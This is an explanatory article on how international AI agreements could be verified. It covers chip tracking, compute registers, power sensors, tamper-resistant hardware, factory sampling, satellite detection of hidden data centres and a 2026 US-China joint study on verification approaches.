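A government that wanted to enforce an AI treaty today would mostly have to depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies to report their own compute use, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

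### What inspectors would need to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the computing work that a state declares really produce the models and outputs it says it did?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules?
- Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres did?
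- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could break the rules?

A state that meant to cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of violations at known sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the state would cheat at a hidden site and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

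*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating chips by tracking them, relying less on searches for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed, while others monitored the factories that make new ones. They could do this with existing technology and would need only permission to enter the sites.

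A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check works only if the chip's cryptographic key stays secret.

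### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, then grouped the possible checks into six layers. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep a protected log of their own work | Each side must trust the chip's makers |
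| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors** | Meters record signals such as power use, and trusted computers check that the declared work explains them | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
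| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may not believe the evidence |

In principle, each complete layer of verification could check compliance alone, and several together would make up for one another's faults. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, six layers would catch it more than 98 per cent of the time. But some layers could fail together. For example, a small, loyal team at an undeclared site might never call a whistleblower hotline or speak to an inspector, and nobody would have fitted taps or sensors to its chips.

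Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states could get round the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. Expert interviews can reveal mistakes in a design, but they can't show that a device would survive an attack by a foreign intelligence agency.

### Accounting for what chips do

Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of everything their chips do. Inspectors would check the register, then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

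How complete the register must be depends on the treaty's limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach the lowest limit in about three hours and the highest in about 116 days.

| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it with every chip | Share of a year's chip time the operator must explain |
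|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ calculations** | 2.8 hours | More than 99.97% |
| **10²⁵ calculations** | 28 hours | More than 99.7% |
| **10²⁷ calculations** | 116 days | More than 68% |

Rough records would be enough to check compliance with the highest limit. Under the lowest limit, the one in MIRI's draft treaty, a violation could go undetected if three hours of records were missing in a year.

Inspectors could test the register by choosing entries at random and rerunning the work to see whether the results match, but the two sides may not agree on whose computer to use. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chip that both sides trust. Simple devices on the network cables record evidence, and isolated computers later examine a random sample of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)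 proposes a related way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips.

A treaty could also make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors had less to count. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. An outside link of one megabyte a second could still carry well over 100,000 words of text a second. But chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and a full update for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), at two bytes each, would take 23 days to send over that link. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this limit, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained fairly small models across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

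If a treaty requires safety tests, inspectors also need a way to test a model without being able to steal it. Confidential computing, a security feature that keeps a calculation private even from the machine's owner, could limit the tests to code that both sides had approved. According to Oxford AIGI, it already works at a limited scale on recent Nvidia chips for data that isn't very sensitive.

### Tests in 2026

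Some of these ideas have now been tested. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector was trained only on permitted work, which meant sitting idle or answering queries, and had to flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

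That is a strong result for a cheap sensor, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also needs a complete and honest baseline recording of permitted work, and without one it can fail with no outward sign. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, detectors trained on known examples of AI training were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but they did much worse against some disguises not included in those examples.

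At the rate in this experiment, 100,000 chips would also produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips, which a large training run should cause, but nobody has tested this approach.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial of monitoring equipment at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting the equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips between them. The institute's own team will try to defeat it without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be public even if they are bad. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent, which might be accurate enough for a limit of 10²⁷ operations but is far too coarse for 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade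 verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs declared work on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field found good progress on the underlying methods but rated some areas, including physical security, as not on track. Testing of the re-running method against attacks had not begun. Both companies would benefit if governments wanted this technology, so the problems they report are more credible than the progress they report.

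### A chip that rivals could trust

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would seal the inspector's device inside the same case as the AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the data going in and out, add up the calculations and sign a statement that, for instance, a training run had stayed below the limit, without having to reveal the model. If somebody broke the case open, the device would erase its secrets or disable the chip. Nobody has yet shown a working version secure enough for a treaty.

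China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust such a device if the other's engineers had designed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could start from an existing design and let experts from every side examine it. However, a deliberate weakness can be very hard to spot, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting some in encryption standards. Engineers from rival states could instead design the device together from scratch and justify every choice to one another.

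If the two blocs couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would lock unless the processors' outputs matched, so a secret flaw in one would be useless without the same flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the cost of security from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors, so the proposal is to put one bloc's case inside the other's.

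A good design is no help if a factory secretly changes it. Aarne and Petrie would station inspectors from each bloc in the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testing centres and examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If inspectors test a share *p* of all devices and *n* of them have been altered, the chance of testing at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. (Aarne and Petrie give this formula but describe it by mistake as the chance of testing none.)

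| Altered devices | Inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Inspectors test 1 in 1,000 but miss half the alterations they examine | Inspectors test 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10% | 5% | 39% |
| **1,000** | 63% | 39% | 99% |
| **5,000** | 99% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

Modest sampling makes it very risky to tamper with chips in bulk. Whether a 63 per cent chance of detection is good enough for 1,000 altered chips depends on the limit, since that many could quickly break the strictest one. Sampling offers almost no protection against a single altered chip, and Aarne and Petrie think one might be enough to steal a powerful model. Factory tests also can't catch tampering that happens later, so Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips and random visits to their owners.

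### How long it would take

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Time still needed | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors and cameras in data centres** | In use in other fields | None, if states grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Whistleblower programmes and interviews** | In use in other fields | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| **Locating chips by response time** | Designed, and recent chips could support it | Feasible in the near future | Ansari |
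| **Slower links between groups of chips** | Designed | Minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Power sensors** | Demonstrated on one chip | No estimate | Kimpson |
| **Taps and re-running of declared work** | Pilots under construction | 18 months to attack a small system | Lucid Computing |
| **Confidential computing** | On sale, but perhaps not secure against states | No firm estimate | Scher and Thiergart |
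| **FlexHEGs added to existing chips** | Designed | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Meters built into new chips** | Designed | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Ansari |

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. If chipmakers began work on built-in meters now, the meters would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The two-year estimate for flexHEGs may also be too short, because the engineers who proposed them say that strong physical security could take several years. Harack and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think existing hardware is enough for some agreements, and that with serious effort states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years.

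IFP, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by optimistic counts. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May, though many presumably work mainly on something else. IFP proposes test clusters, prizes for teams that cheat without being caught or catch others cheating, and a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

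IFP also notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' research and development by 2028. If they are right, the precise verification tools will arrive too late, and an agreement would have to rely on crude ones such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a shutdown as the most reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. IFP warns that without better technology, a plan to slow AI development could end up stopping it. Governments would therefore probably be most reluctant to accept the limits that are easiest to check today.

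### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites are the weakest point of any agreement. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work might reduce the number without a known owner to around a million. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 per cent of them, although it was looking only for very large sites.

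Satellites can find most undisguised sites with the power of 10,000 H100 chips or more. Smaller sites look much like other buildings, and a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The detection threshold of 10,000 comes from a single study based on public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ calculations, but only 28 hours to reach 10²⁴. States could therefore use satellites for much of the checking under a loose limit such as 10²⁷, but would have to depend on tracking chips under a strict one such as 10²⁴. If members tracked every new chip, hidden stocks would at least stop growing.

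But a loose limit would not stay adequate for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁷ calculations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

### Secrets, and a joint proposal

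Closer inspection also involves the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A device attached to a country's best chips might copy a model that cost billions of dollars to build. Most designs therefore try to release only the answer to an agreed question. In one version that IFP describes, an AI system that both sides trust would read the sensitive records, report whether the state had kept the agreement, and then retain nothing else.

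If such tools worked, they would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's argument that inspecting AI reveals too much. But governments would have to trust the tools before connecting them to their most secret systems. Ansari thinks the main objection to tools that can also switch chips off is political, because whoever held the switch would have power over every country that used the chips.

On 24 November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and Britain published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The study describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the mechanisms above, inspections and interviews fit best under oversight, re-running declared work under proofs, and chip tracking and sensors under infrastructure.

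Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. Both governments endorse in some form the principle that humans should control AI, but it is too vague to inspect. A sensor could test a narrower claim, such as that particular chips did no training in November. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, involving officials and companies from both countries. The study binds neither government, but its joint authorship may make it valuable, because each side is more likely to trust a method that its own experts helped to develop. IFP similarly recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of checking an agreement.

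### Why data is harder to check

Inspectors can track chips, but they have nothing similar to track when checking limits on data collection. Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, states can deny advanced chips to others because so few companies make them, and calculations can be counted. Phones, cameras and websites collect data everywhere, no small group of suppliers controls it, and counting records is of little use because anyone can copy them.

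The three of the six layers that rely on people carry over best. For example, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked American intelligence agencies' documents in 2013, which showed the world how much communications data the agencies were collecting.

Rules about how states use data may be easier to check than rules about collecting it, if the use needs many chips. Baker and colleagues list limits on training data among the rules that inspectors could eventually verify for large AI models. IFP suggests that companies could prove they had not trained a model on dangerous virology research. These methods would probably miss a system that searches location records or recognises faces, because it can run on far fewer chips.

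A finished AI model is as easy to copy and hide as any other data, so inspectors have their best chance of stopping a forbidden one while thousands of chips are still training it.
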